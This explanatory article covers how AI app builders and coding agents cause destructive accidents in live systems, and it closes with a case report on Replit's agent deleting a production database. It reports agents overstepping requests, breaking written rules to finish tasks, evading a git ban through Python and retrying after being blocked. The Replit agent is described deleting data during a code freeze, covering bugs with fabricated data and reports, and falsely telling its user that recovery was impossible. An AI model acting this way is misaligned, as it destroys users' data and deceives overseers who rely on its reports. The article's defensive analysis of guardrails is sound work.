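# How autonomous AI app builders damage live systems: the risks behind guardrails on destructive operations

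## What an AI app builder can reach in a live system

An AI app builder, such as Replit or Lovable, turns plain-language requests into a working application. It often also hosts the application's database and puts new versions online. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, does similar work on a developer's own machine or account. Its language model works in a loop, editing files and running commands until the task is done. Earlier AI programming tools only suggested code, and a person decided whether to use it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, trace the failures they study mainly to this shift from suggesting to executing, because a model's error can now change code, settings or infrastructure before anyone has checked it.

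The most damaging accidents happen in production, the live system that users depend on. A destructive operation is any command that deletes or overwrites data, code or infrastructure, whether or not someone can undo it. Developers routinely run such commands on purpose. An agent can also run one by accident during a harmless task, and the amount it destroys depends on what it can access.

### One request, step by step

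When a user asks an AI app builder to "add a phone number to user profiles", the language model cannot make the change alone, because it only takes in and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folder it is working in and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds.

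Some tools do one fixed thing, such as reading a file, while the shell tool runs any command that the user could type. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness can check each path before its own file tools open it, but that those checks do not apply to a program the agent starts through the shell.

To add the phone number, the app builder might first use tool calls to search the code for the profile page and the file that describes the database's tables, without changing anything. It would then edit both files, adding a field to the form and a column to the table description. The database itself would still lack the column, so the app builder would have to run another command that connects to the database and changes its structure. That command needs the database's address and password, which are in the project's settings.

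The agent then runs the tests and may commit the code (save a version of it) and push it to the shared repository. On some hosting services, the push also releases the code. According to Vercel's *Environments*, a push or merge to the main branch starts a production deployment by default, and the new version replaces the old one for all users once the deployment succeeds. If the release fails, the agent may use the hosting service's command-line tool to read logs or change a setting. It is then acting on the hosting account, which may also contain other projects.

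### Environments, credentials and migrations

Developers keep separate copies of a system so that their mistakes don't damage the live one. They write and try out changes in development, test them in staging (which Vercel calls "preview"), and only then release them to production. Prisma, which makes database tools, recommends a separate database for each environment. Prisma's *Mental model* describes development databases as disposable, to be created and deleted on demand, and many database commands are designed for databases of this kind.

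A connection string gives a program the address of a database and the username and password to log in. For the PostgreSQL database system, it looks like `postgresql://user:password@host/database`. Projects usually keep it out of the code, in an environment variable, which is a named setting that programs read when they run. On a developer's machine, these variables are often stored in a text file named `.env`. At Replit, the development and production databases share the variable name `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each environment. This lets the same code run in both without changes, but it also means that a command to change the database can look the same whether it will run on the development database or the live one.

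A developer who pastes the production database's connection string into `.env`, perhaps to look into a bug, points every later command that reads the file at live data. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that giving an agent production credentials is bad practice "but lots of us do it anyway", especially on small projects. Developers can also reach production by mistake, because the first deployment of a new Vercel project goes there and uses the production variables, even if the command specifies a preview.

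Cloud services and code repositories use tokens, secret strings that let a program act on an account. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, gives the basic rule that a token can do whatever its owner can do, within the limits set on the token, called its scope. GitHub's older "classic" tokens can access every repository their owner can, while its newer "fine-grained" tokens can be limited to specific repositories and permissions.

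Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers tokens that cover an entire account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the right scope obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. A token's scope largely determines its blast radius, meaning everything that one command or credential can damage. An account token puts every project in the account at risk, while a token for one project's staging environment endangers only that environment.

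The remaining piece is the migration, a scripted change to the structure of a database. It is usually a file of SQL, the language of database commands, and it sits beside the application's code so that the same change can run first in development and later in production. For the phone number, the core of it is one line:

`ALTER TABLE "user" ADD COLUMN "phone" text`

Madden shows this same migration as Prisma 8 generates it. The migration checks that the column is missing before running the command and that it exists afterwards. Prisma labels the step "additive", meaning that it leaves existing data alone. The other labels are "widening", "data" and "destructive".

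Small changes to the same request can make it more harmful. If the table already has a column `mobile` and the agent renames it to `phone`, version 6 of Prisma's migration tool drops the existing column by default, according to Prisma's *Development and production*. The developer has to edit the migration by hand to keep the numbers. If the agent instead makes the phone number required and gives no default value for existing users, the `db push` command proposes resetting the whole database, as in the example in Prisma's documentation for version 6. Madden reports that Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5 and that Prisma 8 has no reset command.

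### Hosted app builders and coding agents

With a hosted app builder, one company supplies the agent, the database and the deployment, so it can decide what the agent may access. Lovable also manages its users' secrets. The two companies discussed here have made different decisions about access.

Replit, whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025, now gives every app separate development and production databases. It says the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Structural changes still move from development to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but if the user does not confirm that a changed column name is a rename, the column's data is lost. The restriction on the agent applies to the database that Replit manages. Users can also connect an outside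 database by adding its connection string to the project's secrets, and what the agent can do there depends largely on the permissions that string grants.

Lovable announced that from October 23, 2026, every project on its built-in backend would run on a single database, as new projects already did. The published app then uses the same data the user sees while building. To protect that data, Lovable restricts migrations, which change the database's structure. By default, it refuses to drop or rename a table or column, change a column's type, or add a required column without a default value. To rename a column, it adds a new one, copies the data over and leaves the old one in place. Users can relax these restrictions to "Ask each time" or "Always allow". The restrictions cover the database's structure but do little to protect the rows in it, and a user who deletes rows in Lovable's database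 view cannot restore them with an undo.

When a coding agent runs on a laptop, no intermediary company decides what it can reach. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that the agent has the same access as its user, including the user's secrets and login credentials. Even if nobody gives it a token for the hosting account, it can read and use one left in a configuration file from an earlier project. Its blast radius is then everything the developer can reach from that machine, however small the task.

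Most of the research concerns this second kind of tool. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about 13 harnesses, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the top of the list, and studied only agents that work on the user's local files. Al Hasan and Biswas drew their incidents from the public issue trackers of coding tools and models. The evidence on hosted builders is mainly case reports and the companies' own documentation. Findings about coding agents apply only partly to hosted builders, because a hosting company can remove access that an agent on a laptop has from the start.

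### Destructive operations and what can undo them

Destructive operations can damage data, infrastructure or code. Whether anyone can undo the damage depends more on what copies already existed and which options the agent chose than on the command.

| What it hits | Example command | Recoverable when | Permanent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | `prisma migrate reset` | A backup from before the command survives | No backup exists |
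| Infrastructure | `aws rds delete-db-instance` | The command takes a final snapshot or keeps the automated backups | The command skips both, and no other copy exists |
| Code | `rm -rf src` | Git holds a committed version of the files | Nobody had committed or copied the files |

The first command drops the database, creates an empty one, reruns all the migrations and loads any sample data the project defines. This is routine in development, but in production it leaves a database with the correct structure and no customer records.

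The second deletes a managed database at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a few words on the command line determine whether the deletion is recoverable or permanent. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* lists `--skip-final-snapshot` and `--delete-automated-backups` among the options. If someone uses both, recovery depends on an earlier manual snapshot, a copy in another region, or AWS's support staff, who may be able to recover the database for up to six days. AWS also has a deletion protection setting, which is on by default for databases created through its web console. A separate command turns it off, so the setting cannot stop an agent whose credentials allow it to both disable the protection and delete the database.

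Git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code, can restore a committed file with one command, but it has no copy of uncommitted work. Zhong and colleagues also found agents destroying source files without deleting them, by replacing their contents with placeholder text or cutting them to zero bytes. The file names remain, so a glance at the folder doesn't reveal the damage.

A backup can be a snapshot kept with the data or a separate copy, such as an export of the whole database to storage elsewhere. Railway's scheduled database backups are snapshots of the volume, the virtual disk that holds the database. They help after a bad edit, when the volume is still there, but Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping the volume deletes them all. A separate copy survives the loss of the volume. Some providers store backups separately by design. Google Cloud's *About backups*,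 for example, describes a service that stores them independently of the volume, so a customer who loses the volume can restore them to a new one. But if the token that deleted the database can also empty the storage that holds the separate copy, one mistaken run can destroy both.

Replit can return a production database to any second within a window, seven days by default, but this does not change the app's code. Rolling back the code also leaves production data as it is, so after an accident that damaged both, the user has to restore each one and publish the app again.

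### The main guardrails

A guardrail is any measure that prevents, delays, limits or reverses a destructive operation. These are the main ones:

- Written instructions, in the prompt or in a project file, tell the model what not to do, and Vyskočil and colleagues report that agents sometimes disobey them.
- Approval prompts make the harness wait for the user's consent before it runs a tool call; Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* shows how one coding agent combines them with separate permissions for each tool and lists of allowed and forbidden commands.
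- Permission checkers are second models that approve or block an agent's proposed actions in place of the user.
- Sandboxes restrict which files or network addresses a command can reach, although in Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the agent's own shell tool and not the tools that a user connects from outside.
- Limited tokens shrink the blast radius by permitting only the actions or projects that a task needs.
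- Separate environments keep the agent's experiments away from live data; Netlify, another hosting company, gives every agent run its own branch of the database.
- Soft delete means that a deletion takes effect only after a waiting period in which someone can undo it, such as 48 hours on Railway or seven days for a production database that a Replit user has removed.
- Backups allow a restore once the damage is done, and Railway advises its customers to practise one before they need it.

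## Why a harmless request can end in destruction

An agent's credentials usually allow it to do more than the user's request authorizes. For example, if a developer's laptop holds a token for the whole hosting account, an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake could also delete every project in the account.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls an action unauthorized if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. Most software applies a cruder test. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents and found that all three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. If an agent built this way has a tool for deleting databases, the toolkit does not check which database it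 deletes.

### A definition of overstepping

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition of an agent exceeding its request. Lightly simplified, it reads:

`Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)`

- `op` is a single action, such as one shell command.
- `A` is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, openly or by implication, and `∉` means "is not in".
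- `Σ` is the state of the environment: its files, running processes, network connections and stored Git versions.
- `ΔΣ_write` is whatever the action changes in that state, and `≠ ∅` means that there is at least one such change.
- `ΔΣ_read` is whatever the action reads, and `R_sensitive` is a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as login keys and the history of typed commands. `∩` picks out what the two have in common.
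- `∧` means "and", and `∨` means "or".

So an action is overeager if the request did not authorize it and it either changed something or read something sensitive.

Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash (`scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`), two belong to the project (`README.md` and `notes.txt`), and `.env.old` holds the only copy of the production credentials. Deleting `scratch.tmp` or `.env.old` changes the state, but only deleting `.env.old` is overeager, because it lies outside `A`. Opening `README.md` is harmless because the file is not on the sensitive list. An agent that considers deleting `.env.old` but asks the user first has not overstepped either, because it has not yet changed anything. Three of the four coding agents in the illustration deleted `.env.old`. Across 500 varied scenarios, 0.2% to 27.7% of runs included an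 overeager action, depending on the agent and the model.

It is hard to tell which actions a user has authorized, because nobody writes them all out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches", listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. The user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. Anthropic therefore instructs its permission checker to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if it relates to the user's goal.

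Anthropic also separates overeager behavior, where the agent knowingly goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Qu and colleagues' definition does not depend on what the agent believed, so it can cover both. It still fits some accidents badly, because the user authorized the action and keeping the agent within the request would not prevent the damage. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts how Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, assumed it had succeeded, and moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, destroying them. The user had asked for the move. Likewise, a user who approves a database reset, believing that the project's settings point to the development copy, has authorized the command that destroys the live data.

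### Authority lent for another purpose

A "confused deputy" uses power that someone else lent it for one job while doing a different job. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer gave the billing file's name for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

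Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one permission from the customer and another from the company, and no way to mark which one a given write relied on. The mechanism is the same whether or not the customer meant any harm.

One of Qu and colleagues' test runs followed the same pattern. The user asked an agent to deploy a service to staging. The agent found a database password in the command history, copied it into the deployment settings and successfully deployed the service, but the request had not covered using that password.

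A coding agent on a laptop is always in this position. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's argument to harnesses, noting that the programs an agent starts inherit the credentials in its environment variables and that everything runs under one "ambient" authority. Nobody has to select a credential for the task, because all of them are already in effect. A hosting service that receives a valid token cannot detect that the developer created it for a different project.

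*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a strict sense of the confused deputy problem, in which the user lacks the right to a resource and the agent has it. Most accidents with coding agents differ because the developer has the right to delete the database but didn't authorize the agent to do so for the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, but an agent may handle the same request safely one day and not the next, so a few successful trials are little evidence of safety.

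Hardy's remedy was to replace the program's general permission with a reference that both names a file and grants permission to write to it. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a connection to one staging database on a machine that holds no other credentials. This applies least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They valued it mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", rather than as a defence against attackers. They also recommended starting from no access and adding what is necessary. An agent on a laptop instead starts with access to everything its user can reach, and the user has to work out what to remove.

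### What the request leaves out

Access lets an agent do damage but doesn't explain why it would. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early explanation, using the example of a robot whose goal is to move a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A goal that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as unimportant. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be too many other breakable things to list.

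An agent can do damage when its goal leaves out things that matter. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper, calls such damage a negative side effect. The request "Fix the failing migration" leaves out the customer records, the backups and the other projects in the account. One remedy the paper discusses is to keep an agent away from positions where it could easily do harm. A cleaning robot, for example, should not carry water near delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use any there. Least privilege has the same effect by limiting the agent's credentials.

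The paper concerned agents trained on a numerical reward, so its argument applies only partly to today's coding agents. A language model has learned from its training text that people want to keep their databases. It can also read a rule, restate it and break it anyway. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. An AI judge then examined a sample of the violations by agents told to keep going until the task was done. In 87 of the 98 cases where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written it down before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule. They had noted the constraint and given the task more weight, so indifference to the vase describes these runs poorly.

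### Instructions and enforcement

Developers often try to protect a system by writing constraints in the prompt or in a project file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The harness adds this text to the model's prompt, where it affects which commands the model proposes but not which commands the harness will run. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes the same distinction: "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model."

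The chance that an agent deletes a database is the chance that it issues the command multiplied by the chance that the command works. A written rule can reduce how often the agent tries. Cutting attempts from 1 task in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would be a real gain, but each remaining attempt would still delete the database. If the agent's token lacks permission to delete, every attempt fails.

According to *ContextCov* (2026), written rules can fail because the model does not attend to them or because it puts finishing the task first. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a study of 1,650 sessions, found that compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more code during a session. The study used a deliberately trivial rule, so compliance with more demanding rules may decline at a different rate.

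Where a rule appears also matters. Without pressure to finish, the models in Lee and colleagues' study broke a rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it was in a document. In 98.3% of the cases where agents told to keep going broke a rule in a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A warning in a project's documentation is therefore weak protection even if the agent reads it. In one of Qu and colleagues' runs, an agent deleted a folder that contained a file marked "do not delete".

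Some enforcement is weak too. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by doing the same work from a Python script. Removing the credential, or blocking the network address with a control the agent cannot change, does not depend on how the agent phrases its command.

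### Why people approve without reading

Approval prompts are also a form of enforcement, but they are only as good as the user's answers. If a developer sees 100 prompts a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one will appear about every 100 working days. Reading each prompt takes effort and almost never reveals a problem, so developers naturally fall into approving by reflex.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the approval rate doesn't show whether users would notice a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and at some point replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

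The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. But low stakes alone would not explain why they caught less as the session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the results, because it was arguing for its own permission checker. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the results, also thinks confirmation fatigue is real.

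Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that users pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

### A worked example

How much a guardrail helps over a year depends on how many chances there are for something to go wrong. The following numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. A small team gives its agents 5,000 tasks a year, and each task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive error. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such error is:

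`1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 0.39`

A risk that looks negligible per task becomes a 39% chance over the year. A guardrail that stops nine in ten of these errors lowers the chance per task from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the yearly chance to about 5%. That rate is plausible, since Anthropic's permission checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. The testers themselves blocked 13.6%, which would lower the yearly chance only to about 35%.

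A backup reduces the cost of losing a database, but not the chance that the agent will delete it. For example, a permanent loss might cost $100,000, while a successful restore might cost $5,000 in downtime and lost work.

| Protection | Chance of at least one error in a year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | $50,000 |
| Guardrail that stops nine in ten | 5% | $5,000 |
| Tested backup | 39% | $2,500 |
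| Both | 5% | $250 |

The backup must be tested, because if one restore in five fails, the backup alone leaves an expected loss of $12,000, nearly five times as much. It must also survive the error, unlike the one at PocketOS, which a Cursor agent erased together with the production database. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as Vanlightly's example of an email that the wrong person has already read.

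### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every task has the same, independent chance of an accident. Unequal chances alone make little difference. If 50 tasks each carry a 1 in 100 chance and the rest carry none, the yearly risk is still about 39%. A shared cause makes more difference. Suppose one team in ten has left a production password in its settings, every task in such a team carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, and the other teams face no risk. The average chance per task is unchanged, but the chance that a randomly chosen team has an accident during the year drops to about 10%. For a team with the misplaced password, it is over 99%. A guardrail that stops nine in ten accidents lowers that team's chance only to 39%, whereas removing the password lowers it to zero.

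Guardrails can also fail together. If two guardrails each stop 9 in 10 errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1 error in 100 gets past both. But three of the four agents in Qu and colleagues' example deleted the same credentials file, so using one agent to check another may add less protection than this calculation implies. Anthropic found that when its permission checker missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognized the danger but read too much consent into something the user had said. A second checker reading the same vague request could well make the same mistake.

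Agents can also retry after a guardrail blocks them. If a guardrail stops 90% of attempts and an agent makes three independent ones, there is a 27% chance that at least one gets through. In Lee and colleagues' judged sample, violations most often happened when the agent used an emergency option after the normal path was blocked. Claude Code's permission checker limits retries by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row.

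### Don't people make the same mistakes?

People also make destructive errors. Developers have deleted production databases by hand, and Saltzer and Schroeder were worried about accidents decades before coding agents existed. The argument so far doesn't require an agent to make more errors per task than a person. In the worked example, a developer who completes 500 tasks a year with the same 1 in 10,000 error rate has about a 5% chance of a destructive error, compared with a 39% chance for agents that complete 5,000.

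Each task also involves many actions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the median run involved 22 tool calls, or 41 when the harness told the agent to keep going. These actions can follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in, and a single action can affect much of a system. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs), but its permission checker stopped the command.

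An agent may also lack context that a person would have. The person who created `.env.old` may remember why it is there. According to Anthropic, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, so the agent has only the information in its notes, the files and the user's messages. New employees lack that context too, which is a good reason not to give them the production password right away.

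## Case report: the Replit agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building on the platform. Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. He was trying out "vibe coding", or describing software in plain language and leaving the code to an AI. He posted about the experiment as it happened, so the order of events is fairly clear, but many of the details come only from him or from the agent's messages.

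### Nine days of building

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reconstructs the experiment from Lemkin's posts. On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and he called clicking "Deploy" a "pure dopamine hit". By July 17, day 7 by his count, he had started a new project and spent $607.70 on it in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan. He said he wasn't angry about the cost.

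The new project was a database of business contacts with search and matching features. Lemkin later admitted in SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* that he did not fully understand the database structures and logic the agent had produced, and that he had made no backups of his own.

On July 18 he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automated check on one piece of the code). He later said in a video that it had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

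According to some accounts, the agent invented data to hide the deletion. One is the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a collection of incidents. In The Register's chronology, however, Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion, and he later described the fabrication as an attempt "to cover up bugs".

### The freeze, the deletion and the recovery

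Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, which developers call a code freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had ordered "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it confirmed the deletion and said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. It wrote that it had run database commands without permission and had "panicked instead of thinking". NDTV reports that the agent gave empty results from its database queries as the trigger. When Lemkin asked it to score the damage out of 100, it answered 95.

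The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. This was false, and on July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. SaaStr says the false statement "nearly prevented data recovery", because he at first believed it.

He went back to building the same day. On July 20 he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and by his account the agent broke the new freeze seconds later.

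### Which details are established

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit was apparently still working out the cause. Both sides also agree that the data was recovered. According to SFist (2025), Replit said that the data was restored from a backup and that the agent's claim to the contrary was a hallucination. The OECD entry's "permanent data loss" is therefore wrong, as is NDTV's report that the agent deleted a code base.

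The record counts are less certain because they come from the agent's own message. Lemkin repeats them and knew the project, so they are probably about right. But the agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work" when the project was at most nine days old.

The story about panic is weaker still, because an agent writes such an explanation after the event and it may not describe what produced the command. If the queries did come back empty, the data might have been missing before the commands the agent confessed to. Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. Test programs often empty a database so that every run starts from the same state, and on Replit at the time that could have meant the live one. This is a possible explanation, but there is no public evidence that it happened.

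Lemkin's account is also unclear in places. He said he had warned the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS". SaaStr describes these as warnings against making changes during the freeze, but The Register quotes the remark directly after mentioning the fictional people, so it may refer to those instead. The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check how he worded the freeze or whether he later asked for something the model could have taken as permission to resume.

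The Stack also objects that "production" overstates the status of a pet project. The app had not launched, and Lemkin later wrote that it still hadn't shipped, so the deletion did not interrupt a service that customers relied on. The failure of control would have been the same in a launched app, because the agent had write access to the only working copy of the data and used that access after its user had told it to stop.

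### Should Lemkin have known better?

Critics said that Lemkin should have read the manual. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which said that a rollback also reverses "any database changes". Soto (2025) had described the new feature two months earlier in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint recorded the state of the code and the database together, and Neon typically kept up to seven days of history. Lemkin could have looked this up, or tried the rollback button, before accepting that the data was gone.

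The guide was less clear than this suggests, because it also said that a rollback "affects your entire development environment". Someone who had lost production data and assumed that production was separate could reasonably have thought this did not apply to them. In its account, SaaStr accepts some blame for never imagining that development and production shared a single database. It also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback, so the agent lacked information about recovery that was in the manual. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim about recovery from the agent.

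The other criticism is that nothing in the product enforced the freeze, which Lemkin had typed into a chat. A software team can enforce a freeze by withdrawing people's permission to release code, but Replit gave Lemkin no such control. It also had no discussion-only mode, so even a question about the project went to an agent that could respond by changing it.

### Why there was only one database

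Replit shared one database between development and production because this made changes simpler, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit engineering post. When the agent added a column, nobody had to repeat the change in a second database. Users could build an app without knowing what a database migration was. But every experiment and test ran against live data.

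Some users had seen the danger. A self-described newcomer with a live app asked on Replit's forum, in a thread titled *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, how to release an update without overwriting the app's data. Someone replied that separate databases would be ideal but that Replit did not directly allow them.

### What Replit changed

Masad posted on July 20 that Replit had worked over the weekend and begun to roll out automatic separation of the two databases. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, which summarizes the company's announcement, says the change started as a beta for new apps and would extend to existing apps automatically. According to SaaStr, Replit also improved its restore function and gave the agent access to the rollback documentation.

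By October, Replit had added the planning mode that Masad promised. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, describes it as a way to discuss features and draw up task lists without altering the project's code or data.

Of these changes, only the separation would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. Better access to documentation addresses the false statement about recovery. A planning mode helps during a freeze while the user stays in it, but the user has to leave it to get any work done, and SaaStr doubts that it amounts to a real freeze.

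Replit was also giving its agent more independence. In September, it introduced four autonomy levels and described the highest as "completely autonomous planning" (Replit, 2025). Longer unattended runs are easier to justify once the agent cannot write to the live database, but they give the user fewer chances to notice a mistake in the code.

### How Replit works now

Under the current rules, the agent can read production data but cannot modify it. An agent that misread an empty query result today would damage test data, unless the user had connected an outside database.

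The agent's mistakes can still reach live data through publishing if the user approves a harmful structural change. Replit lets users try the update first in a "publish preview", a temporary copy of the production environment with the database changes already applied. Replit suggests checking there that the main features work and that existing data is still there. This is a better test than reading a list of proposed changes, because a user can notice that customer names are missing without knowing which command removed them.

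Under the old system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy wrote to the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the SaaStr incident.

Separating the development and production databases has also made recovery more complicated. The rollback that restored Lemkin's data worked because there was only one database. According to Replit, a checkpoint rollback now returns the code, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier state but "never touches your production database". A user who loses live data and tries the same fix will restore the development database instead.

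To recover production data, the user must choose a restore point in the database settings. Replit lets them preview the old data first, which is worth doing because after a restore they can go further back but not forward. Customers can also turn off the history used for these restores, or shorten it to six hours to save money. Daily backups are a separate option on paid plans, and Replit skips them while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without use.

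The planning mode has also changed. Replit's *Plan Mode* described a separate mode in which the agent did not change code or data. The company's newer guidance says that users can plan "without a separate mode" and should tell Replit explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. If that instruction is the only thing stopping the agent from making changes, the protection is again a message in a chat, much like Lemkin's freeze. A violation would do less damage than it did in 2025, because the agent cannot reach the live database and a checkpoint can restore the rest.

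Lovable, by contrast, uses a single database for both building and the published app. Its restrictions on structural changes would have been little help to Lemkin, who lost rows. Lovable is stricter about planning. Its *Brainstorm in Plan mode* says that code changes happen only after the user approves a plan and the product switches to its agent mode.

### The position of people who do not program

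Lemkin closely resembles the customers these products now target. In Sacra's *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, a product leader at Replit says the company's primary user is a nontechnical business person. By August 2026, more than 50 million people were building on Replit, according to the company. Masad, who once worked on teaching people to code, argues in Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* that people no longer need to learn how. Replit's own engineers, he says, look at code only when it is about to go live, but most of his customers could not usefully review it even then.

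This weakens any guardrail that relies on the user's judgment. An approval prompt is little help to someone who cannot tell a command that reads a table from one that empties it. Writing the prompt in plain language only partly solves the problem. When Replit prompts the user during publishing to confirm whether a changed column name is a rename, the user still needs to know that the wrong answer will delete the column's data.

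Damage is also harder to notice for someone who sees only the finished app, where a list of 4,000 invented people may look like a healthy database. A programmer can count the rows in a table or compare it with a backup. Lemkin describes a less obvious example from a later project, a calculator for company valuations. The agent introduced a rounding error that skewed the results for smaller deals by 37%. The calculator passed his basic tests, and the error went unnoticed for three weeks.

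After an accident, the obvious source of advice is the agent that caused it. A beginner who is told that recovery is impossible has less reason to doubt the answer than a programmer, who may know how such databases usually work. Users also rely on the agent for ordinary questions about the product. In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a user on Replit's forum relied on the agent for what the documentation said, and called the planning mode too dangerous to use because it was not fully guaranteed to prevent code changes.

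Even setting up a guardrail can be risky. In another forum thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a user described trying to follow the standard advice to keep separate databases for production and development. At the time, Replit left users to set up this separation themselves. The user said the agent deleted the database during the attempt. They recovered the data but gave up on separating the databases. This is much weaker evidence than the SaaStr case, because the report is only a sentence or two long, with no logs and no reply from Replit.

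Lemkin kept using Replit, and by the time of SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, his team had five apps in production. He advises beginners to test every claim the agent makes, learn the rollback system before they need it, and collect as little personal data as possible. His most robust precaution is to keep SaaStr's archive of more than ten years of articles on its old WordPress site, which the Replit agent cannot reach, and to use the new apps for things the company could tolerate losing. This precaution requires no technical judgment during an accident.

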